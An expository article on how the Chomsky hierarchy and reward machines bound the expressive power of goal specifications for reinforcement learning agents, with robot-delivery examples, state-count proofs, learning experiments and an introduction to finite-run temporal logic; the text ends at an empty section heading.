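# The Chomsky hierarchy and the expressive power of languages for specifying agent goals

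## Goals as formal languages, and the four classes of the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages into four nested classes. A formal language is a set of finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and the classes differ in the memory a machine needs to recognise which sequences belong to the set. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed the classes in the 1950s while studying the grammar of English. Computer scientists adopted them for programming languages, and they are now also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A goal such as "fetch coffee, then reach the office" is a formal language because it picks out some sequences of events as successes. Its place in the hierarchy shows how much an observer must remember to recognise success.

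### Why a reward may depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho et al., 2019) defines one by six parts: a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀, transition probabilities T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. At each step, the agent chooses an action a in state s. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent initially knows neither T nor r, and must find a policy with the highest possible expected return by trial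 and error.

A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Many ordinary tasks fit that form badly. Camacho and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again, with the reward given when the door closes. A robot could also open the freezer with a bag of peas already in its gripper, take nothing, and close the door. Its last state, action and next state could be identical to those of a robot that did the task. A Markov reward can distinguish the two cases if the state records where the peas came from, but not if it records only the door and the gripper.

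One fix is to let the reward depend on the whole history. A non-Markovian reward function R assigns a number to every finite history of states and actions. The return is then the sum of the terms γⁱR(hᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), where hᵢ is the history up to and including the action at step i. Camacho and colleagues adapt this definition from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

The drawback of this repair is that the best behaviour may no longer be a policy in the sense above. Suppose a delivery robot must fetch coffee and then reach the office, and its state is just the floor square it stands on. (The example resembles one of Camacho and colleagues' test environments, a small grid with coffee, mail, an office and decorations to avoid.) In the corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the robot should turn one way before it has the coffee and the other way afterwards. A policy prescribes the same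 action both times because the square is the same. The robot needs either a strategy, which is a rule that chooses actions based on the full history, or a compact memory of the part of the history that matters. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read events and output rewards, supply such a memory.

### Events, runs and goals

Goals can be hard to write in terms of raw states. If the state is an array of pixels, for example, it is hard to express "the robot is in the office" as a condition on pixels. The programmer therefore first chooses a vocabulary of events, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine", each of which is true or false of any single step. A labelling function then maps each step, written as a triple (s, a, s′), to the subset of events that hold. Because the function takes both the old state s and the new state s′, an event can describe a movement as well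 as a position.

As the agent acts, the labelling function turns its behaviour into a run, which is a sequence of event sets. A trip on which the robot sets off, gets coffee, crosses two stretches of corridor and enters the office gives the run

∅, {coffee machine}, ∅, ∅, {office}.

A goal is then the set of runs that count as success. The simplest reward for it is 1 at every step where the run so far belongs to the set, and 0 at every other step. Camacho and colleagues allow several goals at once, each with its own reward value, and add up the values of the goals that the run so far satisfies.

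A goal defined this way cannot depend on anything the events leave out. Two behaviours that produce the same run therefore either both satisfy the goal or both fail it, whatever else happened in the building.

Each set of events is a letter. A vocabulary of k events gives an alphabet of 2ᵏ letters, so the two events above give four. The coffee machine is not in the office, so only three of them can occur: c for a step at the coffee machine, o for a step in the office, and n for a step at neither. The trip above becomes the word ncnno.

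### Grammars and recognisers

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky defined a language as any set of sentences, finite or infinite, each of finite length and built from a finite alphabet. This definition does not require meaning or a speaker. In *The Chomsky Hierarchy* (2020), an introduction for linguists, Hunter therefore prefers the word "stringset" and finds that "language" only causes distraction.

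An infinite set of sequences needs a finite description, such as a grammar or a recogniser. A grammar produces the members of the set. It has terminal symbols, which are the letters of the alphabet; nonterminal symbols, which must all be replaced by the end; a start symbol; and rewrite rules α → β, each of which permits replacing α by β wherever α occurs. The grammar generates every string of terminals that can be reached from the start symbol by such replacements. A recogniser is a machine that reads a given sequence and accepts it or does not. Recognisers are more useful for goals, since the agent supplies the sequence and what remains is to decide whether to reward it. But the hierarchy began as a classification of grammars, and the rule forms are still the quickest way to define it.

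Chomsky (1959), in *On certain formal properties of grammars*, placed increasingly tight restrictions on grammar rules and showed that each gives a strictly smaller family of languages than the last. In the table below, A and B are single nonterminals, x is a single letter, φ, ψ and β are strings that may be empty, and α and ω are nonempty strings.

| Class | Rule form | Machine | Memory | The robot's goal |
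|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3, regular | A → x or A → xB | finite automaton | its current state | fetch coffee, then reach the office |
| Type 2, context-free | A → ω | pushdown automaton | a state and one unlimited stack | return along the outward path in reverse |
| Type 1, context-sensitive | φAψ → φωψ | linear bounded automaton | a state and a tape in proportion to the run | repeat a route in the same order |
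| Type 0, recursively enumerable | α → β | Turing machine | a state and an unlimited tape | deliver only if the program on the order slip halts |

### Type 3: fetch coffee, then reach the office

A Type 3 rule replaces a nonterminal by one letter, or by one letter followed by one nonterminal, so the string grows from left to right, a step of the run at a time. For the coffee goal, let W mean "without coffee" and H mean "holding coffee", and start from W:

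W → nW, W → oW, W → cH

H → nH, H → cH, H → o

The grammar derives the earlier trip as W ⇒ nW ⇒ ncH ⇒ ncnH ⇒ ncnnH ⇒ ncnno. Every run it generates ends at the first office visit after the coffee, so a robot that stays in the office earns nothing more. Camacho and colleagues build the same safeguard into their version of the task.

The matching machine is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and letter. It accepts a run if the last letter leaves it in an accepting state. Four states are enough here: W, H, an accepting state for arrival, and a dead state for runs that continue past arrival.

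The automaton remembers only which state it is in. *Mechanical Translation*, a progress report by MIT's mechanical translation group, to which Chomsky belonged, refers to finite-state grammars "with no independent memory". Hunter explains the same limit by describing what such a grammar ignores. If two openings of a run lead to the same state, any continuation that completes one also completes the other. A robot that has walked past the office nine times without coffee and a robot that has only just set off are both in W, so the automaton does not distinguish their histories for this goal. Ignoring these differences allows a handful of states to cover infinitely many runs, but it also rules out any goal that requires keeping track of too many of them.

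### Type 2: return along the outward path in reverse

Suppose the corridors have two kinds of landmark, and each time the robot passes one, it produces an event, a for an arch or b for a bench. The robot carries a parcel out, delivers it (event d) and must return by the same route. If it passed an arch and then two benches on the way out, a successful run is abbdbba. The path out can be any length.

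No finite automaton recognises this goal. There are 2ᵐ different outward paths with m landmarks. If an automaton has k states and m is large enough that 2ᵐ is greater than k, two of these paths, u and v, must leave it in the same state. If the robot then delivers and walks back along u reversed, the automaton accepts both journeys or rejects both, but the robot has succeeded only if it went out along u.

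Chomsky made much the same argument in 1956. He counted dependencies, pairs of positions where changing the symbol at one forces a change at the other, and observed that a finite-state grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states to generate a language containing a sentence with m separate dependencies of the right kind. Mirror-image languages have sentences with arbitrarily many dependencies. He argued that English does too, because "if … then" and "either … or" can nest inside one another without limit, and he therefore rejected finite-state grammars as a model of English.

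A Type 2 rule may replace a nonterminal by any non-empty string, which allows letters to appear on both sides of it at once. Three rules describe the robot's return trip:

Z → aZa, Z → bZb, Z → d

Z becomes aZa, then abZba, then abbZbba, and finally abbdbba. Each replacement except the last adds a landmark on the way out and the same landmark on the way back.

The machine for this class is the pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It can add a symbol to the top of the stack or remove the top symbol, but it cannot read anything below the top. To check the return trip, it adds each landmark to the stack on the way out. After the delivery, it compares each new landmark with the top of the stack and removes the top symbol if they match. It accepts the run if the stack becomes empty exactly when the run ends. The stack has no size limit, but the automaton can retrieve symbols only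 in last-in, first-out order.

The delivery event simplifies the machine's task by marking the turning point. Without it, a run would be abbbba, and a machine reading from the left could not determine when the way back had begun. Pushdown automata in general may guess, and they accept if some series of guesses succeeds. The deterministic context-free languages, which a stack machine can recognize without guessing, form a smaller class.

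Chomsky and Schützenberger (1963), in *The algebraic theory of context-free languages*, showed that matching in pairs is essentially all that a stack adds. Roos (2025), in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*, states their result, that every context-free language is a homomorphic image of the intersection of a Dyck language and a regular language. A Dyck language consists of all properly nested sequences of brackets, possibly of several kinds, and a homomorphic image is the result of replacing each symbol with a fixed string. The return trip can be built this way. Each landmark on the way out becomes an opening bracket of its kind, each landmark on the way home becomes a closing bracket, and the delivery becomes one further pair, opened and closed at once. Proper nesting makes the way home mirror the way out, and a regular condition ensures that all the opening landmarks come before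 the delivery and all the closing ones after it. A homomorphism then replaces both arch brackets with a, both bench brackets with b, and the delivery pair with a single d.

Real buildings have finite corridors, so if outward paths have at most some fixed number of landmarks, the goal is a finite set of runs, and every finite set is regular. Chomsky considered the same objection for sentence length. He granted that a finite-state grammar then exists, since a list of sentences is one, but replied that it would be too complex to be useful. By the counting argument, an automaton that handles outward paths of 20 landmarks needs at least 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, while the context-free grammar needs only three rules. Chomsky's reply concerns the size of the description and does not show that a finite-state description is impossible. For paths of three landmarks, the minimum is only eight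 states, and a finite automaton is a sensible choice.

### Type 1: repeat a route in the same order

In an inspection round, the robot walks some route, reports at a desk (event d again), and must then repeat the route in the same direction. One successful run is abbdabb.

This task seems only slightly different from the return trip, but a stack can't handle it. After the report, the machine must start by checking the first landmark the robot passed, which is at the bottom of the stack. To reach it, the machine would have to discard everything above it, which it still needs. The pumping lemma for context-free languages, a standard result, proves that no way of using a single stack will work.

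A linear bounded automaton can do this easily. It is a Turing machine, a finite-state control that moves back and forth along a tape and reads and writes symbols on it, but its tape is only as long as the run or a fixed multiple of that length. To check abbdabb, it crosses off the first a, moves right past the d, and checks that the first letter there is also an a. It crosses that off too, goes back for the next letter, and repeats until no letters remain on either side. It never needs more space than the run takes up.

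The Type 1 rule form lets a nonterminal be rewritten differently in different surroundings: φAψ → φωψ replaces A by ω only between φ and ψ. Hunter notes that one gets exactly the same languages from rules whose right side is never shorter than their left, and rules of that sort are easier to follow here. Nine of them generate the inspection round:

Z → aAZ, Z → bBZ, Z → d

Aa → aA, Ab → bA, Ba → aB, Bb → bB

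Ad → da, Bd → db

The rules in the first line produce each landmark twice, as a lowercase letter for the first round and a capital for the second. The rules in the second line move the capitals right, past the lowercase letters. No rule swaps two capitals, so they stay in order. The rules in the last line move each capital past the d and make it lowercase. For a route with one arch and one bench, the steps are Z ⇒ aAZ ⇒ aAbBZ ⇒ aAbBd ⇒ abABd ⇒ abAdb ⇒ abdab.

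Chomsky's 1956 paper differs on this point, giving the language of doubled strings as an example that phrase-structure grammars cannot generate. As Hunter points out, the grammars in that paper do not correspond exactly to any of the later types. Under the 1959 definitions, the language of doubled strings is context-sensitive.

### Type 0, and the decidable languages below it

A Type 0 grammar may use any rule whose left side is not empty, and such grammars can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Hunter gives an example in which one marker moves along a string of a's and doubles each of them, another moves back, and a third finally removes the markers. The resulting strings are those whose length is a power of two. As a goal for the robot, this would be "pass a number of arches that is a power of two, and nothing else". A Type 1 grammar also exists for this set, so the goal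 belongs in a more restricted class than Hunter's grammar suggests. A language belongs to the most restricted class that has a grammar for it, and it is easy to put a goal in the wrong class because the first grammar that comes to mind may be less restricted than necessary.

A goal that does need Type 0 arises when the order slip carries the text of a computer program. The robot scans the slip, which produces a series of a's and b's, and should deliver (d) only if the program would eventually halt. A Turing machine can recognise the successful runs by simulating the program and accepting if the simulation stops and a single d ends the run. If the program runs for ever, so does the Turing machine. The set of successful runs is called "recursively enumerable" because a Turing machine can accept every run in the set, though it may never halt on a run outside it.

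A better-designed machine cannot remove the asymmetry. If some program could decide whether any given program halts, we could write another program that runs this decider on its own text and then does the opposite of the decider's answer, so the answer would be wrong.

The decidable languages are those for which some Turing machine always stops with a yes or a no. They lie strictly between Type 1 and Type 0, but the original hierarchy does not include them as a class, and no restriction on the form of rules defines them. The robot's goal becomes decidable if the program has to halt within a number of steps written on the slip, because the recogniser can run it for that many steps and then answer. Some decidable goals still lie beyond Type 1. If the slip bears a statement about whole numbers that uses addition but no multiplication, and the robot is to deliver only when the statement is true,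 some algorithm can always decide whether to deliver, but no linear bounded automaton can. Decidability matters for reward because giving a reward of 1 or 0 at every step requires an answer at every step, which no program can guarantee for an undecidable language.

Type 0 does not include every goal either. "Deliver only if the program never halts" lies outside it, because a recogniser for that goal, run in parallel with the recogniser for halting, would decide the halting problem. Chomsky's more general reason for expecting such gaps was that every grammar is finite, so there are only countably many of them, whereas the sets of strings over an alphabet are uncountable. Nearly all sets of runs therefore have no grammar of any type, and nobody could write them down as goals.

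Chomsky's hierarchy classifies sets of finite words, so goals about runs that never end need a related classification. The hierarchy ranks sets of runs by the memory needed to recognise them, so it does not cover amounts of reward or any other objective that is not a set of runs. It also takes the events as given, so the memory a goal needs depends on what the labelling function reports. If the function reports "has coffee" instead of "at the coffee machine", a single step is enough to show that coffee has reached the office. If it reports "this program halts", even the last goal becomes regular.

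## Regular goals and reward machines

A finite automaton can recognise any regular goal, but it only accepts or rejects a run, while a learning agent needs a number at every step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine to supply those numbers, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later tidied the definition. In its simple form, a reward machine over a set of events is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

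- U is a finite set of states, and the machine starts in one of them, u₀;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the episode;
- δᵤ gives the next state, in U or F, for each state in U and each set of events;
- δᵣ gives a reward, a real number, for each state in U and each set of events.

At each step, the labelling function gives the set σ of events that hold. A machine in state u then outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves to the state δᵤ(u, σ). In the general form, δᵣ assigns each state a reward function of (s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details that the events leave out, such as how hard a robot drives its motors. A general machine with a single state can express any Markov reward.

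### Coffee and mail in either order

Suppose the robot must collect coffee and mail in either order, bring both to the office, and never step on a decoration. The events are c (at the coffee machine), m (in the mail room), o (in the office) and x (on a decoration), and n stands for a step with none of them. If these places do not overlap, each step has exactly one of these five letters. In *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan draw a six-state machine for this task with the following moves.

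| State | c | m | o | x | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Coffee | Mail | Nothing | Failed | Nothing |
| Coffee | Coffee | Both | Coffee | Failed | Coffee |
| Mail | Both | Mail | Mail | Failed | Mail |
| Both | Both | Both | Delivered | Failed | Both |

Delivered and Failed are terminal states. The move from Both to Delivered gives a reward of 1, and every other move that avoids the decorations gives 0.

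The designer still has to choose a reward for failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues use 0 in their office tasks, so the best policy can involve risking a broken decoration. With a discount factor of 0.9, a safe route that delivers on the twentieth step has a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. If a shortcut delivers on the fourteenth step but the robot slips onto a decoration three times in ten, the expected return is 0.7 × 0.9¹³, or about 0.178, so the best policy is to take the shortcut. Alechina and Logan use minus infinity, which rules out the shortcut. But the best policy is then to stand still if every route carries some risk, however small.

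The designer must also decide what happens when events overlap. In Alechina and Logan's machine, a delivery counts if a robot holding both items enters the office on a decorated square. The 2018 paper uses the same rule in a coffee-only version of the task, and the 2020 paper changes it so that a delivery counts only if the office square is undecorated.

### Why six states

No smaller automaton recognises this goal. Take the goal as the set of runs that end with the delivery, and check, for each kind of history, which continuations would complete it:

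| History so far | stop here | o | co | mo | cmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Coffee | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mail | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Delivered | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Failed | no | no | no | no | no |

All six rows differ. Two histories that leave an automaton in the same state succeed or fail together after any continuation, so an automaton for this goal needs at least six states. It needs no more than six, because two histories of the same kind have exactly the same successful continuations. (A run that goes on after the delivery counts as Failed here, since nothing can turn it back into a run that ends with the delivery.)

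The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, generalizes this count. Two histories are equivalent for a language L if every continuation that completes either one to a member of L also completes the other. L is regular if and only if this relation divides histories into finitely many classes, and the number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for L.

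As just argued, histories that lead an automaton to the same state are equivalent, so there are at most as many classes as states. This is one half of the proof. For the other half, we build an automaton whose states are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty history. When it reads a letter a, it moves from the class of a history h to the class of ha. Every h in the class leads to the same next class, because equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same letter is appended to both. The accepting states are the classes whose histories belong to L.

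The same count works for rewards if "equivalent" means that every continuation earns the same rewards from that point on. Delivered and Failed are then equivalent because neither leads to any further reward. A reward machine for the task therefore needs only five states, since the sixth only records how the episode ended.

### Equal numbers of pickups and deliveries

Now suppose the robot must pick up one or more parcels and then deliver exactly that many. If p stands for a pickup and q for a delivery, the successful runs are pq, ppqq, pppqqq and so on, or pⁿqⁿ for every n ≥ 1.

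If i and j are different and at least 1, the continuation qⁱ completes the history pⁱ but not pʲ, because pʲqⁱ has unequal numbers of p's and q's. The histories p, pp, ppp, … therefore all fall in different classes, so there are infinitely many classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no finite automaton recognises the goal, so it needs a stack or a counter. No reward machine can reward exactly these runs either, since one that did would yield a finite automaton for them.

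If the robot can carry at most N parcels, the goal is regular, because the equivalence relation has only 2N + 2 classes: N + 1 for the number picked up before any delivery, N for the number still to deliver once deliveries have begun, and one for failure. A limit of ten parcels therefore requires 22 states. The number of states grows linearly with the limit, whereas retracing a route of m landmarks needed at least 2ᵐ states.

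In both papers, Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting how often something has happened as an example of what reward machines cannot express. This is true only of exact counts with no upper limit, since a reward machine can count to any number fixed in advance and can track whether a count is odd or even.

### Pairs of rewards and formulas

Drawing a machine state by state is practical for six states but not for several hundred. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) avoids drawing the machine by attaching rewards to formulas about the past, such as "G holds now, and C held at some earlier step". The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true of the history so far.

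The formula also determines how often the agent is rewarded for success. For a goal G, Bacchus and colleagues distinguish rewarding every step at which G holds, only the first such step, every step from the first success onwards, and a success at most once in every k steps. The first kind of reward gives the agent a reason to stay where G holds, but the second does not. Several formulas can be combined to give a larger total reward for a faster response. Suppose one formula gives a reward of r₁ if G comes one step after a request, another gives r₂ if it comes within two steps, and a third gives r₃ if it comes within three. A response after one step then earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃, while one after three steps earns only r₃.

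Their algorithm turns such a problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by attaching to each state a label that summarises the relevant history. It finds the labels by working out what must have been true one step ago for a formula to be true now, and repeating this backwards. For the reward "Q now, and P two steps ago", with P and Q as the only state variables, the four original states become twelve labelled ones, because each state where Q is false needs two versions and each state where Q is true needs four.

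Some formulas need far more labels. The reward "P held n steps ago" needs 2ⁿ, because the labels must record the value of P at each of the last n steps. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, two histories that disagree about P at one of those steps need different labels, because the agent can wait until that step is exactly n steps back, and then only one history earns the reward. With n = 20, a one-line formula needs more than a million labels.

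*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho et al.) also uses pairs of rewards and formulas, but builds a reward machine from them. The input is a list (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ), where each formula φₖ describes a regular language. The construction has two steps.

First, a translator turns each formula φₖ into a deterministic finite automaton with mₖ states. Existing software does this for temporal logic, but the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

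Second, the automata run side by side. Each state of the reward machine is a list (q₁, …, qₙ) of the automata's current states. When the machine reads a set of events σ, every automaton makes its own move, and the machine outputs the sum of the rewards rₖ for the automata that have just entered an accepting state or moved from one accepting state to another.

The machine gives the same reward as the original list after every history, because automaton k is in an accepting state exactly when the run so far satisfies φₖ. It has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states, one for each combination of automaton states, and at most 2ⁿ different outputs, one for each subset of the rewards.

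Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for the first office visit after fetching coffee and a reward of 2 for the first office visit after fetching mail. It may now make two trips. Each goal has a four-state automaton like the one for coffee in the previous section: without the item, holding it, arrived, and past arrival. The bound is therefore 4 × 4 = 16 states. Only 14 can occur, because a robot that reaches the office with both items delivers both at once. Since "arrived" and "past arrival" earn the same future rewards, merging them in each automaton leaves 3 × 3 = 9 states. The possible outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

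The bound is therefore often loose, but each new goal still multiplies it by that goal's number of states. For ten four-state goals, the bound is 4¹⁰, or just over a million states.

### A common form for specification languages

Camacho and colleagues propose the reward machine as a normal form for reward functions. Programmers can write each goal in whichever language suits it, and a translator converts the goals into a reward machine, so learning algorithms need to handle only reward machines. A list of goals can mix languages because the second step of the construction combines automata in the same way whichever languages they were translated from.

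Linear dynamic logic on finite runs combines temporal operators with regular expressions. Like regular expressions alone, it describes exactly the regular languages. Every formula of linear temporal logic on finite runs has an equivalent finite automaton, but some finite automata have no equivalent formula in that logic.

The scheme covers only subsets of two other languages that Camacho and colleagues discuss. TLA+ is a language for designing and checking concurrent systems, such as computers that share a database. A subset of it translates into temporal logic and then into automata, but the full language can describe a queue that grows without limit, and no finite automaton can record its contents. Golog is a programming language for agents, with conditionals, loops and choices that the programmer leaves open. Subsets of it also translate into automata, but its procedures can call themselves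 to any depth, which finite memory can't track.

So the claim to a common form holds for regular goals and for the regular part of richer languages. It concerns what can be expressed, not how large the resulting machine is. Reward machines can also express more than the lists of pairs, because a general machine can output a reward that varies with the state and action, while the construction from formulas produces only constant rewards.

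### The product process

The robot's position and the state of the reward machine together contain everything that the next reward depends on. The product process is the Markov decision process whose states are these pairs. If L is the labelling function, its transition probabilities are

P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's transitions are random, as before, and the events determine the machine's transitions. The reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which is Markov in the product process even when it is not Markov in the environment. A policy for the pairs earns the same expected return in the product process as in the original environment with the machine running alongside. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for ordinary decision processes will therefore find one here.

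Suppose the office is a grid of 108 cells and the robot has four moves. With the six-state machine, the product process has 108 × 6 = 648 states. Two of the machine's states end the episode, so the robot chooses actions in only 108 × 4 = 432 of these. A table with one value per state and action therefore has 432 × 4 = 1,728 entries, compared with 432 for the grid alone. This is a modest increase for keeping track of what the robot is carrying. With ten independent four-state goals, the same grid would give up to 113 million pairs of cell and machine state.

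### Learning from steps the agent did not take

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it changes only the entry for the pair and action just used, moving it a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the episode has ended, it moves the entry towards r alone.

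But the agent has the reward machine, so it can also work out what reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. For each state ū in U, the agent computes the reward δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the next machine state δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), then updates q(s, ū, a) as if the machine had been in ū.

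Suppose all the entries start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the robot enters the office carrying nothing. Ordinary Q-learning leaves the entry at 0 because the step gave no reward. The counterfactual method makes four updates. Three change nothing, but the same step would have completed the task with the machine in Both, so the entry for Both rises to 0.5. If the robot, still carrying nothing, later moves from the neighbouring cell into the one it entered the office from, the Both entry for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot may therefore have learned the way to the office before it first holds both items.

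These updates are sound because the chance of reaching s′ from s by action a is T(s′ | s, a) whatever state the machine is in, so each imagined step follows the right probabilities. With a table of values, the method converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The 2018 version of the method keeps a separate value function for each machine state, and Toro Icarte and colleagues' proof that it converges relies on each update being an ordinary Q-learning update on the product process. The two versions differ only when neural networks replace the tables.

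The benefit depends on how much the task's stages have in common. If carrying coffee makes the robot slower, the environment's state must include whether the robot is carrying it, or the transitions would not be Markovian. The robot then learns nothing about moving with coffee from steps it takes without it.

### The office, craft and water worlds

The experiments from 2018 to 2020 used three small test environments. The office world is a grid with four tasks, including the coffee-and-mail delivery and a patrol of four marked places. The craft world, a grid modelled on Minecraft, has ten tasks, such as making a bridge, for which the agent must get iron and wood in any order and then use a factory. In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box of moving coloured balls and must touch balls of certain colours, sometimes in a strict order. Because positions and speeds in the water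 world are continuous, the agent used neural networks instead of the tables.

In the 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their method with Q-learning on the product process and with two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each event, such as reaching a coffee machine. Their method quickly learned the best policies for the four office tasks. Q-learning had not found them by the end of training. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies because an agent using a skill for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is on the way to the office. The methods ranked in the same order in the craft and water worlds.

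The 2020 experiments added the counterfactual method and a hierarchical method that takes its skills from the reward machine's transitions. In the office world, the counterfactual method again reached the best policies, while the hierarchical method learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance. The lead over plain Q-learning shrank when the agent had to learn only the coffee-and-mail task, but was much larger in the craft world, where rewards are rarer.

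Those comparisons count steps in the environment. The average running times on all the tasks of each world show the other side of the trade:

| World | Tasks | Runs | Q-learning on the product process | With counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 4 | 60 | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Craft | 10 | 60 | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Water | 10 | 20 | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |

In the craft world, each step of the counterfactual method took about 38 times as much computation, because it updated every state of all ten machines. This is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and wear out its parts, but less so in a fast simulator, where plain Q-learning could take many more steps in the same time. Extra steps do not always help, though. In another test, a simulated robot earned a reward for each lap it ran between two points. The counterfactual method learned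 to run about nine laps per episode, while the standard algorithm still did no better than chance after 30 million steps.

In a second running task, where the agent had to reach a distant point through a chain of checkpoints, the hierarchical method instead performed best and the counterfactual one was unreliable. When only the last checkpoint gives a reward and the agent has never been near it, imagining a different machine state seldom brings the agent closer to the reward.

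Camacho and colleagues also tested reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. Their method computes a value v(u) for each machine state by treating the machine as a small decision process, and adds v(u) − γv(u′) to the reward for a move from u to u′. With γ = 0.9, the coffee-and-mail machine has the values 0.81 for Nothing, 0.9 for Coffee and for Mail, 1 for Both and 0 for the terminal states. Every policy gains the same discounted total of 0.81, so their order stays the same. For example, stepping on a decoration at the start earns an extra 0.81 at once, while waiting for ever in Nothing earns an extra 0.081 at each step, which also comes to 0.81 after discounting. They found that shaping sped up learning in the two grid worlds but not in the water world. In the 2020 experiments, it made every method worse when the agent had to learn all ten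 water tasks.

All of these tests assumed an error-free labelling function. If a sensor misses the coffee pickup, the machine stays in the state Nothing while the robot carries the cup, and the delivery earns no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that perfect event detectors are unrealistic in many settings, and they leave open how a machine should respond to unreliable ones.

Alechina and Logan still rely on the 2020 paper's craft and water results in slides that cite work from as late as 2026. They consider standard algorithms on the product process often good enough for simple tasks, and counterfactual updates worthwhile when a task has many parts. Most of the newer work they describe is about how to generate reward machines. In a 2024 method by Varricchione and colleagues, a planner finds all the partially ordered plans for a task, and the resulting reward machine allows every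 ordering those plans permit. Varricchione and colleagues' 2026 method uses a model checker to find a strategy in an abstract model of the environment and converts the strategy into a reward machine.

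## Linear temporal logic on finite runs

LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite runs, is one of the languages that translate into reward machines and a common choice for tasks that end. It can express only some of the regular languages because it cannot count in cycles. For example, it cannot require that a condition hold at every second step.

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, which may run forever. AI researchers often applied its formulas to finite runs, with little discussion of what changed. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

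### Formulas and their meaning

An LTLf formula combines events with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). It is true or false at each step of a run. If the steps are 0, 1, …, n − 1 and σᵢ is the set of events at step i, then:

- an event A is true at step i if A belongs to σᵢ;
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if φ and ψ both are;
- Xφ is true at i if step i + 1 exists and φ is true there;
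- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The other operators are abbreviations. Fφ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ. Gφ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true at every remaining step. φ → ψ means that ψ is true if φ is.

*LTL and Beyond* translates three goals from its Minecraft-like world:

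| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Make a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order, then using the factory | F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory) |
| At night, stay in the shelter until daylight | G(night → shelter) |
| Always avoid zombies | G¬zombie |

The two halves of the bridge formula can refer to different visits to the factory. The formula still works because the later visit comes after both the wood and the iron. The run wood, factory, iron does not satisfy the formula because no factory visit follows the iron. Since F includes the present step, a robot that got its iron and used the factory in the same step would also succeed. Writing F(iron ∧ XF factory) rules that out.

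The simpler formula for the shelter goal accepts a run that ends at midnight with the robot indoors. G(night → (shelter U ¬night)) looks closer to the English but rejects that run, because U requires daylight to arrive. Both formulas require the robot to be inside at the first step of the night, so it has to set off before dark.

### What changes when runs end

At the last step, Xφ is false for every φ, because there is no next step. The formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the last step, and can be abbreviated as "last". For the same reason, ¬Xφ and X¬φ differ at the last step, where ¬Xφ is true and X¬φ is false. Many formulas need a weak next, Nφ, defined as ¬X¬φ. It is true if φ is true at the next step or there is no next step.

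Some familiar formulas also change meaning on finite runs. On an infinite run, GFφ means that φ is true infinitely often, and FGφ means that φ is true from some point onwards. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that φ is true at the last step. GFφ requires φ to be true at or after every step, so it must be true at the last step, and that is enough to meet the requirement for every earlier step. FGφ requires φ to be true from some step to the end, and that step can be the last. If a designer writes GF charger to make a robot recharge regularly, the formula therefore requires only that the robot be at the charger when the run ends.

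### First-order, star-free and counter-free

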